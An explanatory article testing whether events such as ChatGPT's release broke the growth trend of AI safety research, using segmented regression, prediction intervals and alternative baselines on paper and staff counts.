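# Trend or Break? Testing Whether Events Changed the Growth of AI Safety

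## What does it mean for a growth series to continue its trend or to break?

AI safety is the field of research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, through misuse or through behaviour their developers did not intend. People measure the field's size by counting papers, staff or organisations, and those counts have risen steeply. People often attribute the rise to an event, such as the release of the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. That is correct only if the field grew differently after the event than it would have without it, which a steep rise alone does not show.

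Three large machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024. This jump could be a continuation of earlier growth. The count had already grown more than fivefold between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected it, and a count that keeps multiplying rises by larger and larger amounts even if no event speeds it up. Another possible explanation is that ChatGPT turned researchers towards safety and their papers came out a year or so later.

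Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found a similar jump, from 160 safety papers to 580. They write that "the inflection falls between 2023 and 2024" and say this is consistent with accounts that place the institutional rise of AI safety in 2023. They may be right, but two yearly counts aren't enough to establish it.

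### Steady growth on two scales

A growth series is a measure of a field's size recorded at regular intervals, such as safety papers per year. Its growth rate is the percentage change from one interval to the next. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double if that rate holds, which is log 2 / log(1 + g) intervals for a growth rate g. *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) reports that submissions to the preprint server arXiv have grown by about 9% a year for three decades, which means they double about every eight years. A series growing by 25% a year doubles in 3.1 years.

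Take an invented series that starts at 100 and grows by 25% every year. Nothing ever happens to it.

| Year | Value | Gain over two years | Natural log of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 4.61 |
| 2 | 156 | 56 | 5.05 |
| 4 | 244 | 88 | 5.50 |
| 6 | 381 | 137 | 5.94 |
| 8 | 596 | 215 | 6.39 |
| 10 | 931 | 335 | 6.84 |

On an ordinary chart, the point where this curve seems to bend depends on where the chart stops. Here the curve seems to rise slowly for some years and then turn sharply upward around year 6 or 7, so someone who knew of a notable event in year 6 could easily connect the two. If the same series continues to year 20, where it reaches 8,674, the first ten years look flat and the bend seems to come at about year 16.

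A log scale spaces values by their ratio, so 100 and 200 lie as far apart as 400 and 800. The invented series is a straight line on that scale because every year adds the same 0.223, the natural logarithm of 1.25. A change in the growth rate shows as a change in steepness, wherever the chart stops. The drawback is that small counts look erratic, because three extra papers move a count of 9 as far as 123 extra papers move a count of 370.

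Growth of this kind is normal in the research around AI safety. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reports that the total number of accepted papers at five AI conferences grew exponentially between 2017 and 2025, but it does not settle the causes. Some of the rise in safety papers therefore reflects the growth in AI papers overall. In Silva and Oduro's data, the number of safety papers grew 38-fold from 2020 to 2025, while their share of accepted papers grew about 13-fold.

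### The break equation

Growth at a constant rate is a straight line in logarithms. Two further terms allow that line to change at a date T:

log y(t) = a + b·t + c·D(t) + d·(t − T)·D(t) + error

Here y(t) is the size of the field at time t, a sets the starting level, and b is the growth per period before T, in log units. D(t) is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The error is the difference between each observation and the line. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) uses the same form without the logarithm. It applies it to a design common in public health, where researchers measure an outcome before and after an event such as a new law.

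If c and d are both zero, one rule generates the whole series. Boldea and Hall (2025) call this structural stability in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*. If either is not zero, the series has a structural break, which is a lasting change in the rule. Econometricians tend to call the point where the rule changes a break-point, while statisticians tend to call it a change-point.

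The coefficient c measures a level break, a one-time jump after which growth continues at the old rate. The coefficient d measures a slope break, a lasting change in the growth rate. The next table applies each break to the invented series at year 6. In the level-break column, c is 0.405, the logarithm of 1.5, so every value from year 6 on is 1.5 times what it would have been without the break. In the slope-break column, d is 0.182, which raises growth from 25% to 50% a year and shortens the doubling time to 1.7 years.

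| Year | No break | Level break (c = 0.405) | Slope break (d = 0.182) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 305 | 305 | 305 |
| 6 | 381 | 572 | 381 |
| 7 | 477 | 715 | 572 |
| 8 | 596 | 894 | 858 |
| 9 | 745 | 1,118 | 1,287 |
| 10 | 931 | 1,397 | 1,931 |

The level break produces one year of 88% growth, after which growth returns to 25%. The slope break is not visible at year 6, because no time has yet passed at the new rate, but the gap from the old trend widens for as long as that rate lasts. The two breaks therefore lead to very different forecasts. The level break leaves the field permanently 50% larger than it would have been on the old trend, while the slope break makes it more than twice as large by year 10.

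A slope break and a one-time jump look the same at first. For example, a slope break at year 6 and a jump of 20% in year 7 both give 572 in year 7, and they first differ in year 8. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which deals with learning losses during the COVID-19 school closures, puts the bare minimum for estimating a change of slope at two measurements on each side of the event. Those are enough to draw a line on each side, but not to estimate how far the measurements stray from it.

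The term (t − T) counts time from the event. Without subtracting T, c (the coefficient on D) no longer measures the jump at T. A widely used tutorial by Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, originally printed the equation with time counted from the start of the study, and they corrected it in a *Corrigendum* (2020). *Interpretation of coefficients in segmented regression for interrupted time series analyses*, by Wang, Nonzee and colleagues (2025), explains the error. Both versions give the same two lines, but in the uncorrected one c measures the gap between those lines at time zero, long before the event. For the slope-break column above, c would be −1.09, which could be misread as a two-thirds fall at the event, although the series did not fall then.

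The equation also represents any change in growth as abrupt. A series whose growth rate rises slightly every year has no break date, but a bent line will still fit it better than a straight one.

### Baseline, chance and delay

The baseline is the path we assume the series would have followed without the event. In the equation, it is a + b·t, extended past T. Nobody can observe this path, and Turner and colleagues accept the extended trend as a stand-in only "when modelled correctly". Much of the argument over any break is about whether that condition is met. Safety papers at the three conferences grew by roughly 75% a year from 2019 to 2022. At that rate, there would have been about 150 in 2024 instead of 370. But the rate is a weak basis for a baseline because it comes from only four yearly counts, the first of which was 9.

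Even a correct baseline will miss each observation by a little. A prediction interval is the range in which a new observation should fall, with a stated probability, if the baseline holds. Contaldi fitted a trend to monthly arXiv submissions from January 2010 to November 2022, and the scatter around it had a standard deviation of 0.049 in log units. If that scatter is roughly bell-shaped, about 95% of months should fall within a band of two standard deviations, or about 10%, on either side of the trend. In 2023 submissions ran 2–5% below the extended trend, which is unremarkable for any one month. From January to September 2026 they ran 28–34% above it, well outside the band. A full prediction interval is somewhat wider than this band, and it widens the further the trend is extended, because the slope of the baseline is itself an estimate.

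A test for a break starts from the null hypothesis that nothing changed, which means that c and d are both zero. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012), a set of lecture notes, states this hypothesis as equal coefficients before and after the break date. Researchers say they have found a break when the test rejects that equality. Failing to reject it does not show that the trend continued, because a short or noisy series can hide a real change.

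The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. Wang and colleagues found that hospital admissions for acute coronary events in Sicily dropped at Italy's smoking ban of January 2005, with a p-value of 0.002. The uncorrected form of the equation fits the same lines to the same data, but its coefficient had a p-value of 0.18. Anyone who mistook that coefficient for the drop would have concluded that the ban had no clear immediate effect.

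These calculations usually treat the errors as independent, but in a time series they seldom are. Autocorrelation is the tendency of one period's deviation from trend to carry into the next. A three-year research grant, for example, raises the number of papers in all three years, so three high points may be little more than one piece of evidence. In the simplest model, each error equals ρ times the previous error plus new random noise, with ρ between −1 and 1. Contaldi found ρ = 0.21 in the arXiv data, so by the usual correction, (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), each month counts as about two-thirds of an independent observation. Ignoring positive autocorrelation makes standard errors too small, so analysts find breaks too easily. Turner and colleagues ran six methods, most of which adjust for autocorrelation in some way, on 190 published series. Depending on the pair, two methods disagreed about significance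 at the 5% level in 4% to 25% of cases.

The response lag is the time between an event and its first effect on the series. Papers accepted in 2023 may rest on work begun in 2022, so a response to an event at the end of 2022 could appear in the 2023 count, the 2024 count or both. Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise researchers to choose the lag, and whether to test for a level or a slope break, before they look at the outcome. They used coronary admissions as their example because the heart responds quickly when exposure to smoke stops. Lung cancer would have been a poor choice because its lag is long and variable. The lag for safety papers is somewhere between the two. An analyst free to pick any lag from zero to two years can match a jump in 2024 to almost any event in 2022 or 2023, and to some events in 2024.

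### The candidate events

A candidate event is a dated event that someone proposes as the cause of a break. For AI safety these are the usual ones:

- July 2014: *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines more capable than people.
- January 2015: the Puerto Rico conference on the future of AI, which the Future of Life Institute organised.
- December 2015: the founding of OpenAI.
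- March 2016: the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, over the champion Lee Sedol.
- February 2019: GPT-2, an OpenAI language model.
- Mid-2020: GPT-3, its much larger successor.
- February 2022: the launch of the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker that drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It collapsed with the exchange in November 2022.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT.
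- March 2023: GPT-4 and, in the same month, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.
- May 2023: a one-sentence public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

The events should not all affect the series in the same way. New grant money would plausibly raise the field's level once, losing it would lower the level, and a lasting shift in what young researchers want to work on would change the slope. The events are also unevenly spread. The last six, counting the Future Fund's launch and collapse separately, fall within fifteen months, and a yearly series has only two observations for that period.

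### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says "ChatGPT made AI safety take off" is making three claims: that the growth series broke, that it broke at about the time a response to ChatGPT would be expected, and that ChatGPT caused the break. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a later one can be false even if the earlier ones are true.

A growth series has broken if one constant rule cannot account for the whole record. Dating the break is a separate problem. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, lists testing for a break of unknown timing and estimating its timing as distinct innovations. Testing at a date chosen beforehand does not establish that the break happened then. Boldea and Hall caution that a significant result may reflect a change at some other date, because adding a bend to a line can improve its fit even when the bend is in the wrong place.

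Contaldi's arXiv analysis gives strong evidence that growth changed, but the date of the change depends on how many breaks the model allows. The analysis is a preprint, and an AI agent did the calculations and wrote the first draft under his direction. When he allowed the trend one break after the pandemic, the best date was the turn of 2022 to 2023, with a plausible range from October to February that includes ChatGPT's release. When he allowed two breaks, the fit improved again. The later break fell between December 2025 and February 2026, and the earlier one moved to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release. He concludes that the earlier break cannot be separated from the recovery after the pandemic.

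Showing that an event caused a break requires evidence from outside the series, because anything else that happened at the same time fits the date equally well. Even for the Sicilian smoking ban, which has an exact start date and 59 months of data, other causes are possible. Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that Italian hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart damage since 2000, and a change in diagnosis can change the number of recorded cases without changing anyone's health.

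## What do the AI safety series show, and why do studies date the acceleration differently?

Several AI safety series could be used to test for a break. They count different things by different methods, and their growth rates range from about 21% to more than 100% a year. The studies behind them also give different dates for when growth sped up, from 2015 to 2024.

### Papers at the large conferences

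The counts of 101 safety papers in 2023 and 370 in 2024 come from a series that covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers work on the most advanced models and on misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The other classes are fairness, the reliability of ordinary models, and general performance.

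Silva and Oduro covered the same three conferences and seven more: one on AI in general, three on language processing and three on ethics. Their first pass sorted papers into similar classes and kept a paper when in doubt. A second, more detailed pass dropped papers in which safety was only a side note, which reduced the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182. They give a total and separate counts for 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025, which leaves 126 papers for 2021 and 2022 together. If growth was even over those two years, about 51 of these papers appeared in 2021 and 75 in 2022.

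| Year | Accepted papers, three conferences | Safety papers, three conferences | Growth on the year before | Safety papers, ten venues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | | |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 189% | 34 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 19% | 126 with 2022 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 110% | 160 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 266% | 580 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 101% | 1,282 |
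| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | | |

The two series agree closely on 2024, when the count grew by a factor of 3.7 in one and 3.6 in the other, but they are not independent. For 2020, 2022 and 2023, both datasets contain the same number of accepted papers from the three shared conferences, and those conferences supply 59% of the papers that Silva and Oduro classified. Both teams also used DeepSeek models, gave them only titles and abstracts, and defined their classes in nearly the same words. If DeepSeek models tend to mistake some kind of paper for safety research, the mistake will appear in both series.

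Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Gemma 4, a model from another family. The two models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98% of cases in the first pass and 85% in the second. Much of the second-pass agreement could be due to chance, since Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

The second pass makes the measured growth much steeper. Silva and Oduro report that it lowered safety's share of accepted papers by 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year. After the second pass, the share rises thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%. Adding the 1.5 to 2 points back gives a rise from 2–2.5% to about 8%, or three- to fourfold. Their conclusion that the trend does not depend on how generous the first pass was therefore holds for its direction but not its steepness.

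### A broader count of articles

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to find articles on AI safety, security and related concerns in a database of academic literature. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 such articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315%. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, published a year later, reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%, which it calls "a notable uptick relative to the longer-term trend".

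Growth of 315% means that output multiplied by 4.15. Each window covers five yearly steps, so the annual rates are:

- 2017–2022: 4.15^(1/5) − 1 = 32.9%
- 2018–2023: 4.12^(1/5) − 1 = 32.7%

Both five-year totals come to about 33% a year, so the five-year figure is not evidence of an uptick. ETO also mentions an especially big jump in 2023, which could still be true. Both windows include the growth from 2018 to 2022, so if the data had stayed the same, the totals would differ only because the second window replaces growth in 2018 with growth in 2023. Growth in 2023 would then have been almost exactly as fast as in 2018. It could have been faster than in the years between, but that would be a return to an earlier rate.

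The data probably changed between the two posts. American authors appear on 40% of the articles in the first window and 30% in the second, although the windows share five of their six years. If the data had not changed, the American share would have had to fall to about one in seven in 2023 alone. More likely, ETO revised its database or the way it assigns nationality. It updated the database between the two posts, and it describes its numbers as estimates. Comparing the two posts therefore mixes growth with changes in the data.

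In both posts, safety makes up about 2% of all AI research, so under ETO's definition it grew about as fast as AI research overall. At the three conferences, however, safety's share of papers rose from 1.0% in 2022 to 6.1% in 2025.

### Staff and organisations

Another series counts people. Its compiler listed 70 organisations and research groups that work on technical AI safety, with about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025. Exponential curves fitted to the years from 2010 give annual growth of 24% in organisations and 21% in FTEs. A second list covers policy, governance and advocacy, with about 500 FTEs and annual growth of roughly 30%. The compiler fitted a straight line to this list, so the 30% must be an average, because adding the same number every year gives a smaller percentage increase as the total rises.

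The compiler estimated each organisation's safety staff in 2025 from team pages, LinkedIn and published work, and used that number for every year since the organisation began. The list gives Google DeepMind 30 safety FTEs and a start date of 2010, so the series includes 30 DeepMind FTEs in 2010. Someone who remembered the field in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people then worked on existential risk from AI, against about 50 in the series, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high. Growth from the published list's 56 FTEs in 2015 to 620 in 2025 is 27% a year. Starting from 30, it would be 35%.

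The method also hides the changes that a test for a break is meant to detect. The series can rise only in a year when someone founds an organisation. If existing companies had doubled their safety teams in response to ChatGPT, the extra staff would raise the figure for every year back to each company's founding, so the series would not jump in 2023.

Applying the compiler's rule to the published list gives about 150 FTEs in 2020 and 260 in 2021, an increase of about 70%. More than a third of that increase comes from the AI company Anthropic, because the rule counts all 40 of its 2025 safety FTEs from 2021, the year it was founded. Growth then falls to about 50% in 2022, a third in 2023 and 15% in 2024. The line climbs steeply after 2020 on an ordinary chart, but on a log scale it has been flattening since 2021. Neither pattern is reliable evidence about when people joined the field.

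Omitting organisations that have closed causes an error in the other direction. The compiler searched the web in 2025, partly with an AI research tool, and such searches mostly find groups that are still active. The technical list includes only three that closed, all in 2024. Other groups probably closed between 2010 and 2023, and leaving them out makes the early figures too low and growth too fast, while using present staff numbers for past years has the opposite effect. The list does not show which error is larger.

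The 2022 edition of the series used a different rule, which assumed that each organisation started with one FTE and grew linearly to its present size. That edition gave fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016, while the 2025 edition gives more than 100. The compiler attributed the difference to the change of rule and the addition of organisations that the first edition had missed. A reader noticed that the revisions all went upwards and suggested that the latest count might be too low by 50–100%, because each edition adds people who had already been working for years.

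The staff series also leaves out most people who do safety research at organisations without a safety label, and much of the growth in conference papers comes from these researchers. This is one reason the number of papers can double in a year when the staff count barely changes.

### Partial years and missing conferences

Missing data in the final year can look like a slowdown. Safety papers at the three conferences seem to have grown by only 34% in 2026, from 744 to 999, but the 2026 count excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. By Silva and Oduro's figures, NeurIPS supplied 43% of all papers at these conferences in 2025. Safety papers make up a similar share of each conference, so ICLR and ICML probably accepted about 425 of the 744 safety papers in 2025. Growth at those two conferences would then be about 135%.

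The same problem came up when a reader of the staff series remarked that the latest points looked like an S-curve, with growth levelling off. The compiler replied that it was only September 2025 and the year's remaining organisations were still to come. That explains a low figure for 2025, but not the fall to about 15% growth in 2024, which was a complete year. A more likely reason for the 2024 fall is that new organisations are small and hard to find at first. If so, every edition will seem to level off at its end, and the next edition will show the levelling-off at a later date.

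Other studies also have incomplete final years. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) counted papers at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025, but its 2025 data lack NeurIPS and ICML. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and closed its search on 1 November 2023. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) searched the Scopus database on 26 January 2020 for papers up to the end of 2019, but Scopus may not yet have indexed all of that year's papers.

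Gaps can also occur in the middle of a series. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) attributes a dip in AI papers in 2012 to conferences that did not take place that year. When the count recovers the year after such a gap, the rise can look like a level break. Silva and Oduro's data have a small gap just before the jump, because NAACL, a language-processing conference, did not meet in 2023. It accepted 561 papers in 2024. If 4% of those were safety papers, the same share as across all ten venues, NAACL added about 22 of the 580 safety papers that year. Without them, the count would have multiplied by 3.5 instead of 3.6, so the gap explains very little of the jump.

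### The claimed turning points

| Source | What it counts | End of the data | Claimed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Papers on technical safety, ethics and policy | 2019 | 2015 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 reviewed papers | November 2023 | 2016 |
| Staff series, technical | Organisations and FTEs | September 2025 | About 2020 |
| Staff series, non-technical | Organisations and FTEs | September 2025 | About 2023 |
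| ETO | Articles, broad definition | 2023 | 2023 |
| Silva and Oduro | Papers at ten venues | 2025 | 2023–24 |

People picked all of these dates by looking at a chart or a table, not by running a statistical test for a break. The dates differ partly because the sources count different things and partly because their data end in different years.

Juric and colleagues searched for eleven topics, including fairness, privacy and explainability (methods that make a model's decisions understandable). Explainability contributed most of the growth. In Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review, the largest group of papers deals with noisy data and outliers. Silva and Oduro would put most work of this kind outside safety. Of 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller, who also use a broad definition, had labelled safety, Silva and Oduro gave only 27% the same label. They classed most of the rest as reliability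 or general machine learning.

The accelerations in 2015 and 2016 therefore occurred largely in a different body of work, and they may not be specific to safety. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* reports that publication sped up after 2015 in every AI subfield it covers, and suggests deep learning and larger datasets as causes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also assume that deep learning explains part of the growth they found. Their chart begins in 2015, so 2016 is the first year in which it could show growth.

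A broad definition of AI safety can even produce an acceleration that doesn't occur in any of the topics it covers. Suppose that 600 papers a year deal with older topics and grow at a constant 15% a year, while 10 papers deal with a new topic and double every year. The total grows by 16% in the first year, 22% in the fourth and 53% in the eighth, because the new topic's share keeps rising. A study of all the papers would therefore find an acceleration that a study of the new topic alone would not. Juric and colleagues' data contain such a mixture, because papers on AI policy were rare until 2018, long after the growth in other topics had begun.

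The definition also affects how fast the field seems to have grown in recent years. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched conference papers for keywords on safety and on related topics such as toxicity and misinformation. It found about 600 safety papers in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, or growth of about 50% a year. Over the same period, the narrower count at the three conferences grew by about 150% a year. A keyword search is crude, and there were too many papers to check the results by hand. But we would expect this difference if newer topics grew quickly while older ones, which only the broad definition includes, grew slowly.

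### The bend that moves

The end of the data matters because the apparent bend in steady growth moves with it. On both the ten-year and the twenty-year chart of the invented series, the curve seemed to bend at about 40% of its final height. If that is roughly where people see a bend, then a series growing at a steady rate g appears to bend this many years before its last observation:

log 2.5 / log(1 + g)

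The technical staff series grew by 21% a year, so the result is 4.8 years, which puts the bend in 2020. Silva and Oduro's count grew by an average of 107% a year between 2020 and 2025, so the result is 1.3 years, which puts the bend between 2023 and 2024. Both dates match those the sources give, and steady growth at the average rate would have produced them without any break.

The 40% is only a rule of thumb. Using 30% or 50% instead moves the date for the staff series to about 2019 or 2021, but hardly changes the date for the conference papers. The rule works less well for the non-technical staff series, where growth of 30% a year would put the bend in 2021 or 2022, but the compiler saw it around 2023.

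Ending one series in different years has a similar effect. If the three-conference series had ended in 2022, it would have passed 40% of its final value between 2019 and 2020. Ending in 2023 moves that crossing to between 2021 and 2022, and ending in 2024 moves it to between 2023 and 2024. Adding 2025 doesn't move it again, because the jump between 2023 and 2024 is so large. People looking at the same series in successive years could therefore have credited its growth to different events.

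Other series that run to recent years also commonly show growth accelerating near the end. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and reports a sharp increase from 2024 onwards. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* describes the exponential growth of AI conference papers as accelerating from 2022, and notes that a single year's increase between 2023 and 2025 was larger than the total for 2017. A constant growth rate eventually produces an increase that large too. At 25% a year, a series that starts in 2017 first has a yearly increase larger than its starting total in 2025.

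The moving bend does not affect percentage growth, however, so it cannot explain everything in the conference data. Growth at the three conferences was 266% in 2024, compared with little more than 100% in the years before and after. That is unusual, although with so few years of data it is hard to tell how unusual.

Some of that jump may come from how the classifiers define safety. Silva and Oduro's rules count a paper on adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it) as reliability research if it studies a narrow image-recognition model, and as safety research if it studies a large language model. A researcher who moved from the first kind of model to the second would add a paper to the safety count even if their interests hadn't changed. Many researchers did move to large language models. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 900 papers on generative AI in 2022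 and 9,000 in 2025, when they made up half of all papers at the venues searched. Counting robustness papers on both kinds of model the same way would show how much of the 2024 jump remains.

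## What would have happened without the event?

The three large conferences accepted 370 safety papers in 2024. We can compare that number with two forecasts, both based on the four yearly counts from 2019 to 2022. If the count had been rising by a fixed number of papers each year, we would have expected about 71, and 370 would be far outside the range of likely values. If it had been rising by a fixed percentage, we would have expected about 150, and 370 would be well within the range. Every claim that an event changed the field relies on a baseline like one of these, whether or not the baseline is stated.

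### Five kinds of baseline

A straight line assumes that the count rises by the same number every year, while an exponential curve assumes that it rises by the same percentage.

A logistic curve begins like an exponential and then levels off towards a ceiling. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) considers it as a model for the growth of science. The growth rate is b·(1 − y/C), where y is the current size, C is the ceiling and b is the growth rate while the field is still small. When the field reaches half its ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to half of b.

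The ceiling is very hard to estimate from early data. Suppose a field has 48 papers in 2022 and would grow by 68% a year if nothing limited it. In 2024 it would have 136 papers with no ceiling, 135 with a ceiling of 10,000, and 125 with a ceiling of 1,000. Real counts are much too noisy for us to tell these apart. For the same early growth, a logistic baseline always gives a lower forecast than an exponential one, so it makes a high count look more like a break.

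Another option is to model safety's share of all accepted papers instead of the count. This removes the growth that safety has in common with the rest of AI research, but it understates the event's effect on safety research if the event also sped up AI research as a whole. ChatGPT may have done so, since the total number of accepted papers at the three conferences grew by 7% in 2022 and by 32–38% in each of the next three years.

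The last option is a random walk with drift:

log y(t) = log y(t − 1) + m + e(t)

Here m is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm, and e(t) is a random shock. Each year's growth starts from the previous year's actual count, so a year that comes in 50% too high also raises all later years by 50%. This is plausible if a good year brings in researchers who then stay in the field. With an exponential trend and independent errors, the same year would have no effect on later ones.

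In this model, a level break is one very large shock, which differs from the shocks of ordinary years only in its size. A slope break is a lasting change in m.

### Forecasting 2024 from four counts

The counts for 2019 to 2022 are 9, 26, 31 and 48. Their average is 28.5, and the midpoint of the four years is 2020.5. The best-fitting straight line rises by 12.2 papers a year, so the forecast for 2024, which is 3.5 years after the midpoint, is:

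28.5 + 12.2 × 3.5 = 71

For the exponential, we fit a line to the natural logarithms of the counts, which are 2.20, 3.26, 3.43 and 3.87. Their average is 3.190 and the slope is 0.520, equivalent to growth of 68% a year. (The rate of 75% given earlier used only the first and last counts.) The forecast is:

3.190 + 0.520 × 3.5 = 5.009, and e^5.009 = 150

The usual formula for the prediction interval around a fitted line is:

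forecast ± k · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)²)

The number of observations is n, the year we want to forecast is t*, and the average of the observed years is t̄. The typical distance of the observations from the line is s, which we get by adding up the squared distances, dividing by n − 2 and taking the square root. The multiplier k comes from Student's t distribution. For a 95% interval, k is 1.96 with a very large sample but 4.30 with four observations, because four is only two more than the minimum needed to draw a line, which makes the estimate of the scatter unreliable.

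The three terms under the root represent three sources of error. The 1 is the scatter of the new observation, 1/n is the uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term is the uncertainty about its slope. For 2024 they are 1, 0.25 and 2.45, so uncertainty about the slope contributes most. If the estimated slope is slightly wrong, the prediction's error grows with every year that we extend the line, so the interval widens too.

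For the straight line, s is 3.8 papers, so the interval extends 31 papers either way, from 40 to 103. For the exponential, s is 0.285 log units, so the interval extends 2.36 log units either way, which is a factor of 10.6. The interval therefore runs from 14 (150 divided by 10.6) to 1,590 (150 multiplied by 10.6).

The exponential interval widens very quickly:

| Year | Forecast from 2019–2022 | 95% prediction interval | Actual count |
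|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 89 | 13 to 621 | 101 |
| 2024 | 150 | 14 to 1,590 | 370 |
| 2025 | 252 | 15 to 4,260 | 744 |

The actual counts all fall inside the interval, but this is only weak evidence that the trend continued. The 2024 count would have fallen outside the interval only if it were more than 33 times the 2022 count, so almost any effect that ChatGPT could have had would have gone undetected.

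The width of the interval also depends on what we assume about the scatter. If chance in counting were the only source of error, a count of 9 would typically be off by about 3 and a count of 370 by about 19. Poisson regression is based on this assumption and gives more weight to the larger counts. It predicts 123 papers for 2024, with an interval of about 68 to 221, which excludes 370. But the assumption is hard to defend, because research fashions, changes to the conferences and classifier mistakes also add scatter. If we instead estimate the scatter from the four counts, the interval becomes wide enough to include 370 again.

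### Adding 2023, the share and the random walk

Including the 2023 count of 101 raises the exponential forecast for 2024 only from 150 to 166, but makes the interval much narrower, between 55 and 495. The interval shrinks because the multiplier k falls to 3.18 with five observations, and because 2024 is only one year past the data.

Adding 2023 to the baseline is safe only if ChatGPT had not yet affected the papers accepted that year. If it had, the baseline includes some of ChatGPT's effect, and the comparison understates that effect. Leaving 2023 out avoids this problem but leaves a nearly useless interval. The choice depends on the response lag, so an analyst should make it before looking at the 2024 count.

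These are the results for each baseline except the logistic curve, whose ceiling the data cannot determine:

| Baseline | Years used | Forecast for 2024 | 95% prediction interval | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2019–2022 | 71 | 40 to 103 | 370, outside |
| Straight line | 2019–2023 | 105 | 33 to 177 | 370, outside |
| Exponential | 2019–2022 | 150 | 14 to 1,590 | 370, inside |
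| Exponential | 2019–2023 | 166 | 55 to 495 | 370, inside |
| Share, exponential | 2019–2022 | 1.85% | 0.25% to 13.6% | 4.2%, inside |
| Share, exponential | 2019–2023 | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.1% | 4.2%, inside |
| Random walk | 2019–2022 | 147 | 4 to 5,200 | 370, inside |
| Random walk | 2019–2023 | 185 | 47 to 721 | 370, inside |

Using the share instead of the count makes little difference. A share of 1.85% would have been about 165 of the 8,905 papers accepted in 2024, close to the 150 that the exponential predicts for the count. Growth in the conferences therefore explains only a small part of the jump.

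For the random walk, the yearly changes in the logarithm of the number of papers up to 2023 are 1.06, 0.18, 0.44 and 0.74. They average 0.60, or growth of 83% a year. The 2024 change of 1.30 was the largest in the series, but the earlier changes vary so much that it is not clearly exceptional. The 1.06 is the least reliable because it comes from a rise from only 9 papers to 26. Without it, the forecast for 2024 is 159 papers, with an interval of 39 to 652, which still includes the actual count of 370.

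The 2025 count was closer to the random walk's prediction than to the exponential's. The exponential fitted to 2019–2023 predicts 286 papers for 2025. A random walk that starts from the 370 papers of 2024 and grows at its earlier average rate predicts 677. The actual count was 744, so the series did not return to its old path after 2024. This makes a one-year fluke in the 2024 count unlikely, but we would see the same result after either a level break or an ordinary but large shock in a random walk.

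### Is the exponential a good default?

Only the straight line makes 2024 look like a clear break, so whether there was one depends largely on whether a straight line was a reasonable baseline. A straight line fits the four counts up to 2022 better than an exponential does, explaining 96% of the variation compared with 89%, so the case for the exponential has to come from other evidence.

One reason to prefer the exponential is that the straight line, extended back to 2018, implies an impossible −2 safety papers, while the exponential implies about 7. To justify a straight line, we would also have to explain why the field should add about 12 papers a year regardless of its size.

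When researchers train new researchers, a field grows in proportion to its size. If each researcher trains one new researcher every four years, and everyone stays and does the same, the field doubles every four years, or grows 19% a year. New research groups and new supervisors also mostly come from existing ones. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price thought that science as a whole grew this way. Bornmann and colleagues quote him as saying that "the bigger a thing is, the faster it grows".

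Bornmann and colleagues tested this idea with publication counts from four literature databases, the longest of which goes back to the seventeenth century. A single exponential gives growth of 4.1% a year, or a doubling time of 17.3 years. They then allowed the rate to change at dates that the model estimated from the data. The fit improved enormously, and they concluded that constant growth over the whole period was not realistic. The model with four segments gives these rates:

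| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
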